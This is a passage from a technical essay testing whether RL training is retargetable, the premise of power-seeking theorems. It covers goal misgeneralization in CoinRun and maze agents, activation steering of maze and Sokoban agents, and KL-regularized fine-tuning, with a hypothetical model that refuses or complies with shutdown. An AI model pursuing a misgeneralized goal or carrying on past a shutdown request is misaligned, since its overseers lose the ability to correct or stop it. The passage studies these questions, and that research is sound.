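Newer work covers more tasks with a single agent. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, a 2026 conference paper, introduces a benchmark of 200 tasks and an agent, Newt, that receives a written instruction for each. Changing the instruction makes the same trained network attempt a different task but does not change the reward the network was trained on. For Newt, the parameter θ is the whole collection of 200 rewards, so testing retargetability would mean permuting them and training again. The benchmark also supplies demonstrations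 of every task, which could make exploration much easier, but a reward produced by an arbitrary permutation comes with none.

### Rewards that agree on every training level

Changing a reward may fail to redirect an agent for reasons other than poor exploration. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play games well, then changed the levels to find out what the agents were pursuing. In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The researchers trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

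A second reward function could give 10 points for reaching the end of the level and nothing for the coin. On the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end are the same event, so both functions award the same points at the same moments, and training on either gives the same policy. A permutation that swaps the value of "coin in the middle of a level" with that of "end of a level without a coin" therefore doesn't affect training, and its flip rate is zero. The same reasoning applied to the rooms that DQN never reached, but here the agent is competent. Langosco and colleagues' experiment shows which of the two rewards the agent's behaviour matches on new levels, which reasoning alone can't predict.

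The researchers then mixed in some levels with randomly placed coins. When these made up 2 per cent of the training levels, agents missed the coin far less often, and adding more helped further. At 2 per cent, about 2,000 of the 100,000 levels have randomly placed coins, so in nearly every training run the agent would encounter many levels on which the two reward functions disagree, and swapping the functions could change the outcome of training.

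Langosco and colleagues changed the levels but not the reward, so they ran only half of a retargeting experiment. The other half would be to train agents on the same mixed levels, reward them for reaching the end instead of the coin, and check that they now run past the coin. It seems very likely that they would, since the agents in the original experiment ran to the end without any reward that singled it out.

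Some games need more variety in training than others. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level would collect coins anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the mouse learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and made the region larger. The agent got better at mazes with cheese anywhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

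The training algorithm also affects what an agent pursues. *CoinRun* (2023) again trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, and this agent also failed to pursue the coin. A second agent, which used an algorithm called ACE, did pursue it. ACE kept learning on the new levels without receiving any reward there. Both agents received the same rewards, so the difference came from the rest of the training process.

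In Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests, a reward for collecting keys and a reward for opening chests do not agree exactly. The agent walks through a maze collecting keys, each of which opens one chest, and only opened chests earn reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth fetching. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Rewarding keys instead of chests would give the agent points at different moments during training, so the swap could in principle affect what it learns.

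*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the keys-and-chests game with an alternative reward function that rewards collecting keys as well as opening chests. On most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that pursues the alternative reward still ends up opening chests, so these levels barely distinguish the two goals. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the alternative reward usually leads to long detours for surplus keys. Training on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests could therefore produce quite similar policies under both rewards, even though the rewards differ. Nobody can predict from the rewards alone how much those policies would differ on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests.

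Further experiments on CoinRun also suggest that an agent may not have learned a single goal. PPO trains two outputs together, a policy (the "actor") and an estimate of future reward (the "critic"). Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor continued through it in all 114 cases, as though the goal were to move right. To use the agent's learned goal as a theorem's parameter, one would need to specify whether that goal is the one suggested by the actor's behavior or the one suggested by the critic's estimates.

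### The same reward with new seeds

Repeating a training run on one reward gives an estimate of P(A | θ), on which the definition depends. Henderson, Islam and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018) that a few runs can be misleading. They trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked as though they came from different algorithms.

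Their results are scores, and a lower score need not mean that the agent ended on a different side. A later study examined the agent's choices directly in another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes. In the original, the agent learned to find a yellow line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases, so it followed colour over shape. This percentage counts choices rather than separately trained agents.

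*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports training more than 1,000 agents on a simplified maze, always 5 × 5 and without dead ends. The agents appeared to recognise the goal through one of the image's colour channels, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the training with the same reward but a new seed could change which object an agent preferred. Comparing one run before a permutation of the reward with one run after it could therefore show a change in preference that the permutation did not cause.

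Training repeatedly on one reward could also test the assumption that goals are drawn uniformly, which Krakovna and Kramar make and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states as a named premise. If the assumption held for the coloured objects, we would expect about half of all agents to prefer the gem and half to prefer the red line. Agents that detect the goal through a colour channel do not fit this prediction well, because their preferences depend on the colours of the test objects.

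### When one reward follows another

Continuing to train an existing agent on a new reward often takes less training than starting again, but the earlier training can get in the way. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues described one such problem, that agents rely too heavily on their earliest experience. In an extreme demonstration, they updated an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 steps of experience and then trained it normally. It struggled to recover even after almost a million more steps. A fresh network could learn well from the experience that an affected agent had collected, so the problem was in the network rather than the data. They address it by resetting the network's last layers from time to time and retraining them on the stored experience.

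Primacy bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on early experience, can affect retargetability even if the reward never changes during a run. If a permutation puts a small reward near the start and the largest one far away, the agent's earliest successes will all involve the small reward. An agent with this bias may keep seeking the small reward even after finding the largest one.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied a more gradual problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network on a long series of image-classification tasks, and its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. PPO's performance also deteriorated when they used it to train a simulated ant to walk while repeatedly changing the friction between its feet and the ground. To prevent this, they continually reinitialised a small fraction of the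 network's least-used units. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (2025), Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues instead limited how much each update changes the network's outputs for data outside the current batch.

None of these experiments permutes a reward, and in the ant experiment the ground changed but the task stayed the same. They still give a reason to expect lower flip rates when an agent already trained on one reward is trained on a new one than when training starts from scratch.

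In a continued run, θ is the whole sequence of rewards, because the final policy may depend on all of them. Suppose that training has two stages and that each assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, cherry and apple in some order, as in the Pac-Man example. Each stage has six possible arrangements, so there are 36 sequences. Suppose also that the agent always ends at the outcome with the highest reward in the first stage. If the first stage assigns 10 to death, the agent ends at death under all six arrangements of the second stage.

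Over all 36 sequences, however, the same agent dies in 12 and survives in 24. An agent that completely forgets the first stage has the same counts. Swapping the values of death and cherry in both stages redirects either agent from death to the cherry. So a network that has lost its plasticity may be impossible to redirect afterwards, even though the whole training process was perfectly retargetable.

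### A direct test in a small environment

A small model and a simple gridworld would be enough for a direct test. An episode ends when the agent enters any of ten marked cells, each with a different value. One cell, an off switch near the start, makes up A, and the other nine, rooms at various distances, make up B. If the agent reaches none of them before time runs out, the episode counts toward neither A nor B, because counting it as "staying on" would let an agent that has learned nothing meet the condition trivially.

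The experiment would then go as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the permutations and train on each from scratch, with many seeds.
2. Pick out the rewards that favour the switch over all the rooms together.
3. For each of these, swap the value of the switch with that of each room in turn, and train from scratch again.
4. Calculate the flip rate q of each of the nine swaps.

Suppose, purely hypothetically, that the sample contains 300 rewards, of which 40 favour the switch, 240 favour the rooms and 20 favour neither. The nine swaps might then give these results:

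| Rooms (hypothetical results) | Rewards flipped, out of 40 | Flip rates |
|---|---|---|
| three nearest | 36, 36, 32 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 |
| three in the middle | 20, 16, 12 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 |
| three farthest | 4, 2, 0 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.00 |

The flip rates add up to 3.95, so q averages about 0.44 over n = 9 swaps. If the swaps never produce the same reward twice, the nq bound implies that room-favouring rewards outnumber switch-favouring ones by at least 3.95 to 1 in the whole orbit, subject to sampling error. For a perfectly retargetable process, the bound would be 9 to 1.

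The ratio in the sample is 6 to 1, but an agent that ignores its reward and usually wanders into a room could produce a similar one. The swaps rule out that explanation here. They also show that most of the bound comes from the nearer rooms, and that longer training or better exploration would have to raise the other flip rates.

Collisions, where different swaps turn two switch-favouring rewards into the same room-favouring reward, need a separate check. A sample of 300 from more than three million permutations will almost never contain both members of such a pair, even if these pairs are common in the orbit. Whenever a swap yields a room-favouring reward, the experimenter can apply the other eight swaps to that reward and train on the results. Each swap undoes itself, so any switch-favouring reward found this way also flips to the same room-favouring reward. If m of the nine swaps lead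 back to switch-favouring rewards, each of those flips should count as only 1/m. If m were 2 throughout, the bound in the example would fall from 3.95 to about 2.

With too few seeds, an experimenter can also misclassify a reward. Suppose agents trained on a certain reward end at the switch 60 per cent of the time and in a room otherwise. A majority vote over 5 seeds, the number Hafner and colleagues used for most tasks, would wrongly classify this reward as room-favouring 32 per cent of the time. The error rate falls to 15 per cent with 25 seeds and about 2 per cent with 101. Misclassification can inflate the flip rate, because a room-favouring reward that looked switch-favouring by chance may well appear to flip when the experimenter retrains. Training agents with a second batch of seeds on every apparently switch-favouring reward would catch most of these errors.

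With 25 seeds per reward, the 300 original rewards and the 360 swapped ones require 16,500 training runs, before any check for collisions. A smaller version with one switch and four rooms has only 120 permutations, so 3,000 runs would cover the whole orbit. Every swap then gives a reward already in the data, and the experimenter can count flips, collisions and the final majority without sampling rewards. Repeating this smaller version with the switch far from the start, where an untrained agent seldom reaches it, would also take little compute and would help find out how much of the result depends on the layout.

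Neither version covers an off switch that never appears in training, the case that matters most for power-seeking. To test that case, an experimenter would train agents in a building without a switch, permute the values of the rooms between training runs, and add the switch only after training. The permutations could then affect the choice to shut down only through what the network had learned about rooms, much as the coin's position in training affected what CoinRun agents did on new levels. Every agent might walk past the switch to its favourite room, whichever room that was, in which case the agents would meet the condition only trivially.

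## Experiments that steer a policy after training

Even the smaller version of that test would take 3,000 training runs, whereas steering an already trained network takes none. When a network processes an image, each of its units produces a number, called an activation. An experimenter can overwrite some of these numbers while the agent is acting, without changing the weights. Several groups have redirected game-playing agents in this way, and one of them describes its agent's goals as "retargetable". This is a looser sense of the word than Turner and Tadepalli's, since nobody changed the reward. Still, the experiments may be indirect evidence about the training process, because they reveal something about what it produced.

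### A maze agent with two destinations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Turner proposed and supervised the project. The agent is a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters, trained by PPO on mazes in which the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. In new mazes, it sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes to the top-right corner, and occasionally to neither.

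To find out what decides this, Mini and colleagues looked at decision squares, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese often enough that always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4 per cent of the time. A logistic regression (a simple statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes) did better, at 82.4 per cent, using only three distances:

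- from the cheese to the corner, in a straight line;
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps;
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line.

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The effect of the third distance is odd, because an agent that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly would care about the number of steps, not the straight-line distance through the walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which one prevails. A single preference that weighs the cheese against the corner by distance would fit the same data. Either way, the agent does not simply have "cheese" or "corner" as its goal, which is a problem for theorems that take one learned goal as their parameter.

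The agent was less attracted to cheese farther from the top-right corner in all 13 of Langosco and colleagues' networks that were trained with the cheese in regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 squares. With the other two networks, one trained with the cheese in a single square and the other in a 2 × 2 region, the agent did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

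A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations whose positions correspond roughly to places in the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and found 11 channels in which high values track the cheese's position.

They checked this by resampling, replacing the activations in those channels with ones recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 11 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, it changed in 40 per cent. The gap shows that the channels carry the cheese's location to the part of the network that chooses actions. The 40 per cent is not a flip rate, however, because it counts any change of action, not only changes towards the new location, and because the new location may lie down the same branch as the old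 one, in which case the action should stay the same.

A second check gave weaker results. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, resampling the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 0.88 per cent when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26 per cent when it was in a random place. For 11 random other channels, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. The chosen channels are therefore sensitive to the cheese's location, unlike the random ones, but they also seem to carry other information.

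In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed a single activation out of 32,768. They set one position in channel 55 to +5.5, a strength they chose by trying various values in one maze. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. In a variant, they raised the same position in all 11 channels to +1.0.

The paper also tests two steering vectors, which change the whole layer at once. The cheese vector is the layer's activations with the cheese present minus its activations in the same maze without cheese. The top-right vector is the layer's activations in a maze altered to have an open path into the extreme top-right corner minus its activations in the original maze. Subtracting the cheese vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and adding the top-right vector made it more likely to turn towards the corner. However,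 adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner.

The two vector edits that worked push the agent towards the corner where the cheese was placed during training, and the two that failed would have drawn it away from that corner. If A is the corner and B is everywhere else, only the channel edits redirect the agent from A to B.

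### What a path probability of 0.65 means

To measure how well the channel edits work, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each open square of a maze in turn, and calculated a *normalised path probability*. Their mazes have no loops, so there is one shortest path from the start to any square. If that path takes t steps, the score is

(probability of the right action at step 1 × … × probability of the right action at step t)^(1/t).

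This is a geometric mean, so it measures how likely the agent is to take the right action at a typical step, and length alone does not lower a path's score. On 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695.

These figures are geometric means of the probability of the right action at each step, not the percentage of attempts in which the agent reached its target. If the agent takes the right action with probability 0.647 at each of ten steps, it completes the path without a mistake about once in 80 attempts. It may still arrive after pausing or doubling back, which the score does not count. The score can also be high when the agent usually fails. Suppose the agent goes the right way with probability 0.95 at each of 19 corridor steps, but with probability 0.05 at the one junction. The score is 0.82, higher than either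 average, although the agent nearly always takes the wrong turning. A geometric mean over steps therefore does not show which destination is more probable.

Steering scores fall as the target gets farther from the path between the start and the top-right corner, partly because the unedited agent is also less likely to go to those squares. The edits raised the score above the unedited agent's at every distance, but raising a small probability may leave the corner the most likely destination. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks the cheese through parts they did not find.

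### Treating the edit as the parameter

Turner and Tadepalli's definition can also be stated for edits. For a fixed maze without cheese and a fixed trained network, let θ be a list with one entry for each position where an edit is allowed. One entry is 5.5 and the rest are 0, so permuting θ moves the edit. P(A | θ) is the probability that the edited agent is in A when time runs out.

Channel 55 has 256 positions and the full game grid has 625 squares, so some neighbouring squares share a position. Targeting either square makes the same edit, which would violate the requirement that different permutations give different results. One must therefore count positions, not squares. Θ should also exclude positions that correspond to walls, because the agent can't go there.

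Suppose that ten positions remain, and that A contains only the corner and B contains the other nine. The agent obeys an edit at the corner or at any of the four positions nearest its usual path, but goes to the corner when the edit is at one of the five distant positions. Six edits then favour A and four favour B. No permutation can turn all six edits that favour A into edits that favour B, because a permutation sends different edits to different edits and only four favour B.

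Because of the distance effect, this example fails the definition's first condition, that the permutation must turn *every* A-favouring parameter into a B-favouring one. Swapping the corner with a distant position exchanges two edits that both lead to the corner. Swapping it with a nearby position makes one of the six A-favouring edits B-favouring and leaves the other five unchanged, so the flip rate is 1/6. Together, the four nearby swaps guarantee a ratio of B-favouring to A-favouring edits of at least 4/6 to 1, which is exactly the ratio in the orbit.

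The agent could still be retargetable despite the distance effect. If it ignored only one of the nine positions outside the corner, two edits would favour A and eight would favour B. Four permutations, each moving the corner and the ignored position onto a different pair of obeyed positions, would then make the agent 4-retargetable. But choosing these permutations requires knowing which edits the agent obeys, and anyone who knows that can count those edits directly. For a parameter with a single distinctive entry, the theorem's premise holds exactly when its conclusion does, so the theorem predicts nothing that the experimenter has not already measured.

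Mini and colleagues do not report how many positions the agent obeys in this sense, and we can't work it out from their path probabilities. Even a complete count would describe only one set of weights, trained on one reward. It would not show where agents end up after retraining from scratch on a different reward.

### A new goal or a false belief

Steering is closer to Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which holds the training reward fixed and permutes the agent's learned goal. The theorem assumes that a trained network takes the best available actions for whatever goal it has. If an edit to channel 55 gave the agent a new goal, the experiment would test that assumption, and the network would fail at distant squares.

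The edit may instead change the agent's representation of where the cheese is and leave its goal unchanged, just as someone who goes to the wrong room because of a false report about the coffee still wants coffee. Mini and colleagues found that in many mazes, but not all, subtracting the cheese vector changes the agent's behaviour in the same way as hiding the cheese. A cheese vector from one maze also works in another if the cheese is within about two squares of the same place, so the vector seems to encode a location rather than a general desire for cheese. This might also explain why adding the vector has no effect, since the agent can already see the cheese.

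The two descriptions predict the same final position in a single maze, because an agent that wants cheese and believes the cheese is in the far corner behaves like one that wants to be in the far corner. They differ in which other goals the agent could be made to pursue. Moving the apparent cheese cannot make an agent avoid cheese or look for a gem, although an orbit can easily contain rewards for such behavior. The locations that an edit can specify therefore cover only a small part of the goals that permuted rewards could define.

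### Plans in Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push may make a level unsolvable. Three studies edited agents that share a recurrent design called DRC. This design carries information from one move to the next and performs several rounds of computation before each move. The agents learned by model-free reinforcement learning, so they weren't given a model of how the game works.

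In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the agent's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that is trained to predict one piece of information from a network's activations. One set of probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off each square. Together these predictions trace routes, which Bush and colleagues interpret as the agent's plan.

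They then added the probes' vectors to the activations to make the network represent a different route. The test levels offered a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. Each edit marked squares on the short route as "never" and pointed the agent, or a box, towards the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Depending on the layer, the edits succeeded 90 to 99 per cent of the time for the agent's own path and 56 to 81 per cent for a box's. Vectors from random probes, scaled to a similar size, succeeded 28 to 34 per cent of the time for the agent's path and 4 to 32 per cent for a box's. The random results varied widely between probes, so disturbing the right squares is sometimes enough to stop the agent taking the short route.

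In every success, the edit changed the agent's plan, but the boxes still ended up on the targets. If A and B are groups of final positions, as in the power-seeking argument, then in most of these successes the edit did not move the agent from one group to the other. A and B could instead be groups of routes, but then the result would be about how the agent solves the level, not the outcome it brings about.

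Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits on hard levels and included probes for something closer to a goal, the next target the agent would fill. In Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a group with some of the same members edited individual channels of the same network directly, without probes. Both papers measured how often an edit could produce at least one of the alternative actions it was meant to produce:

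| What the edit represents | Method | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| the agent's next action, pooled over the board | channels | 99.7 |
| the agent's next action, at its own square | channels | 98.9 |
| the path of a box | channels | 86.3 |
| the path of a box | probe | 82.5 |
| the path of the agent | channels | 53.2 |
| the path of the agent | probe | 20.7 |
| which box to move next | probe | 15.1 |
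| which target to fill next | probe | 13.2 |

The edits closest to the network's output are the most successful. Setting the channels for the next action controls the agent's movement almost directly, so it would work even on an agent with no goals. The edit that comes closest to changing what the agent aims at is the least successful. This comparison is slightly unfair to the target edits, because the probe for the next target predicted the agent's behaviour much less accurately than the box probe, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that also penalises missed cases) of 54 against 86. A better probe might steer better. The figure for the agent's path in the channel edits is low because those channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

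Two further observations from the 2024 experiments suggest that the rest of the network can counteract an edit. First, the box edits usually failed when the new direction would have left a box stuck against a wall. Their success rate is 82.5 per cent if one working alternative direction is enough to count as a success, but 49.3 per cent if every alternative direction is counted separately. Second, when the experimenters stopped editing partway through a bad plan, the agent in most cases found a better plan and followed it. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest this may be because they edited only one square at a time, so the activations for other squares still contradicted the edit. It could also be described as an agent defending its goal. On either account, the network's behaviour depends on more than the representation they edited, much as the maze agent still went to the corner when the edit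 was far away.

### Fitting the edit to a reward

Mini and colleagues designed their edits by hand, and the Sokoban groups looked for representations of a plan. Another approach is to start from a reward and calculate which edit would increase it. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) shows why this can matter even in a very simple environment.

The agent had learned to cross a small gridworld to a goal it could reach by an upper or a lower route. Without steering, it took the upper route 43 per cent of the time. The first method tried was contrastive steering, in which the edit is the difference between average activations on the two routes. Neither this nor two more elaborate methods that compare activations from the two routes changed the agent's choices much.

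The network has no memory, so its activations depend only on the current observation. At the square where the routes separate, that observation is the same whichever route the agent is about to take, so subtracting the activations for one route from those for the other gives zero. The activations differ once the agent is on one route or the other, but an edit built from those differences represents the agent's position and need not affect its earlier choice of route.

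Poupart and colleagues instead ask how a small change to the activations h would affect the probability of each action. They average

(return − baseline) × (gradient, with respect to h, of the log probability of the action taken)

over a batch of runs, where the return is the total reward that followed the action. This is the ordinary policy gradient, applied to activations instead of weights. The result is one vector, which they add to the activations at every step. Rewarding the upper route raised its probability to 82 per cent, and rewarding the lower route raised the probability of that one from 57 to 83 per cent. Fine-tuning the weights on the same rewards did slightly better, at 86 and 92 per cent.

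This result comes closest of all the steering results to Turner and Tadepalli's definition, because the parameter is again a reward. The procedure fits a vector to the reward while the network stays frozen, then runs the agent with the vector added. Swapping the rewards for the two routes reverses which route is more probable, so the procedure is simply retargetable from either route to the other on this two-member orbit.

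This case is easy, however, because the agent already took both routes often, so a small batch of its own runs included both routes and their rewards. If it took the upper route only once in a thousand runs, most such batches would contain no examples of it, and a reward on that route would have no effect, for the same reason that rewards in unvisited rooms had no effect on DQN. Demonstrations can supply the missing examples. In this gridworld, a single demonstration of each route gave almost the same results as the agent's own runs.

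The method was less reliable in a football simulation, where Poupart and colleagues applied it to four ready-made team policies. In their main comparison, a vector fitted to reward passing raised one team's completed passes from 6 to about 30 per match, while fine-tuning that changed the policy by a similar amount overall had no visible effect. They also fitted vectors to each team's own play for three aims: completing passes, winning back the ball and shooting. On average, the intended behaviour was more frequent than in the unsteered team in five of the twelve combinations of team and aim, and less frequent in seven. Each average covers only five matches and the results vary widely, so several of these differences may be noise. Still, a reward that can redirect a policy between two routes in a gridworld may fail to redirect one when the effect depends on eleven players and an opponent.

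Other methods train a second component to steer the policy. *Diffusion policies* generate a robot's action by gradually refining random noise, and *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward to learn which noise to start from. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), a second policy observes a team of robots and learns by reinforcement to edit the activations of the frozen policy that controls them. In both cases, Turner and Tadepalli's definition would apply to the frozen policy and the steering component together, because one could permute the reward and retrain the steering component. But the frozen policy limits what the two can do. If no starting noise leads a diffusion policy to open a certain door, then retraining the steering component with a permutation that moves the reward behind that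 door cannot get the robot there.

### How far steering is evidence about training

The argument for treating steerability as evidence of retargetability is that a network may be able to reuse its navigation to pursue a new target. If one part of the network represents where the target is and the rest finds a way there from any starting point, further training would only have to change which object the first part responds to in order to send the agent after a gem instead of the cheese. The navigation, which is presumably the hard part to learn, could stay the same. Mini and colleagues' edit to channel 55 suggests that their network is organised at least partly this way, since changing one number can alter a whole route. If so, continued training on a new reward should redirect the agent with relatively little data.

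These experiments edit a trained network, but when the process starts from random weights, the definition concerns training from scratch, and a new network has no channel 55. A defender of retargetability can reply that PPO built such a channel when the reward was on cheese, and that a gem differs from cheese only by a few coloured pixels, so PPO would probably build one for gems too. This seems right for swaps between objects that are equally easy to see and reach. It gives little reason to expect the same when a reward moves from a nearby place to a distant one, because an edit bypasses exploration. Steering can send an agent to a square that it would never have found by training with a reward there.

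The representation also depends on which levels training included. The networks trained with cheese in one square, or in a 2 × 2 region, did not follow cheese outside the top-right region, even though they had the same design, algorithm and reward for reaching cheese as the network that Mini and colleagues edited. The steerable channels in the 5 × 5 network may therefore result more from the variety of cheese positions than from any general tendency of PPO to produce redirectable agents. A designer who changed only the reward, and not the levels, would not necessarily get the same variety of positions for the new target.

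Steerability can also occur without retargetability, and vice versa. If the maze network were trained further on any reward, with a learning rate so small that its behaviour hardly changed, it would remain as steerable as before. Yet this training would be almost insensitive to its reward. Conversely, contrastive steering failed in Poupart and colleagues' gridworld, but fine-tuning on a reward easily redirected the same network. An edit may fail only because the experimenter looked for the goal in the wrong place.

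*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* shows how much the method of editing can matter. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model small mazes written as text, and made a second version of each by moving the agent or the goal so that the correct action changed. Copying one layer's activations from the second version into the first never changed the model's action in 456 attempts, while copying all layers' activations always did. The success is not surprising, because replacing every layer's activations for the maze text comes close to showing the model the other maze. The single-layer failures suggest that the information is spread over many layers, not that the model is hard to redirect, since changing the maze in the prompt did redirect it.

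Steerability still has some value as evidence despite these objections, but nobody has measured how much. An experimenter could start with Langosco and colleagues' 15 maze networks and measure the share of edit positions to which each agent can be steered. They could then add a second object to the mazes, train new agents under each of the 15 conditions with the rewards for the cheese and that object swapped, and record the flip rates. If the conditions that produce the most steerable networks also have the highest flip rates, researchers could use steering to predict which training processes are retargetable without training new agents. If the two are unrelated, we would learn little about what another reward would have produced, even from a perfect set of controls inside a trained network.

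## Evidence from reinforcement learning on language models

Developers of language models nearly always train a network to predict text, and usually show it examples of good answers, before they use reinforcement learning to reward it for the answers it writes. The network therefore has strong tendencies before it receives any reward, and developers often add a penalty for departing from them. A permuted reward has to overcome both to change which answer the trained model prefers. With the penalty, we can calculate how large a difference in reward this takes, because we can measure how likely the starting model is to give each answer.

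### The reward gap needed for a flip

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights to continue stories and summarise articles. People chose the best of four samples, a second network learned to predict their choices, and PPO trained the language model on that network's scores. Without a penalty, training for positive sentiment produced strings of repeated words instead of sentences.

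For a given prompt, let π_ref(y) be the probability that the starting model, or *reference policy*, gives response y, and let π(y) be the same probability for the model in training. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward r(y) with

r(y) − β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The average of this logarithm over the model's own responses is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient β sets how much each unit of divergence reduces the reward.

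We can work out what perfect training on this penalised reward would produce. The task is to choose probabilities π(y) that add up to 1 and maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the steps. Add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

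r(y) − β (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

The best policy is therefore the starting model, with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this to compare any two responses:

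log(π(A)/π(B)) = log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

Suppose the starting model prefers A, and A also has the higher reward. Swapping the two rewards makes B more probable exactly when

(reward gap)/β > log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)).

If the starting model chooses A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01, the logarithm is about 4.6, so the gap must exceed 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 4.6 at β = 1. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have a variance of 1 on the starting model's outputs, and used β = 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. A gap of half a standard deviation would have been enough for both. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as common, where a gap of 0.005 would be enough.

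However small β is, some reward gaps fall below the threshold, and for those the best policy favours A both before and after the swap. So when the starting model prefers A and Θ contains every possible pair of rewards, even perfect training is not retargetable from A to B. If the rewards are equal, the best policy keeps the starting model's odds between A and B at any β. This happens, for example, when both answers are correct and the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

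For sets of outcomes, B is more probable than A when the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over B exceeds the same sum over A. Suppose a model can respond to a shutdown request by complying (A) or by carrying on in one of four ways (B). The starting model complies with probability 0.96 and chooses each way of carrying on with probability 0.01. One response earns 1 and the others earn 0, so the orbit has five reward functions. At β = 0.2, the best policy is more likely to carry on than comply whenever one of the four responses in B has the reward. Every flip succeeds, and B leads by four to one, as the theorem requires. At β = 0.25, the best policy is more likely to comply under all five reward functions, so every flip fails. Multiplying all the rewards by 0.8 has the same effect as raising β from 0.2 to 0.25, so the size of the rewards matters as well as their order.

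GX-Chen and colleagues checked the condition in a simulation. A familiar response had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of about −4.05 under the starting policy, while a less familiar one had a reward of 1 and a log probability of about −5.95. The two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy switched from the familiar response to the other between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

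In practice, training may stop short of the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum for one of their tasks, and after two million sampled continuations their model was still well below it, although longer training closed most of the gap. If the starting model gives a response once in ten million attempts, a reward gap of about 1.6 at β = 0.1 is enough in theory to make it the most likely response. But unless its probability rises during training, there is an 82 per cent chance that the response never occurs in two million samples, in which case its reward has no effect. For responses that do occur, the bias of softmax policy gradients towards the starting policy also slows the change in probability.

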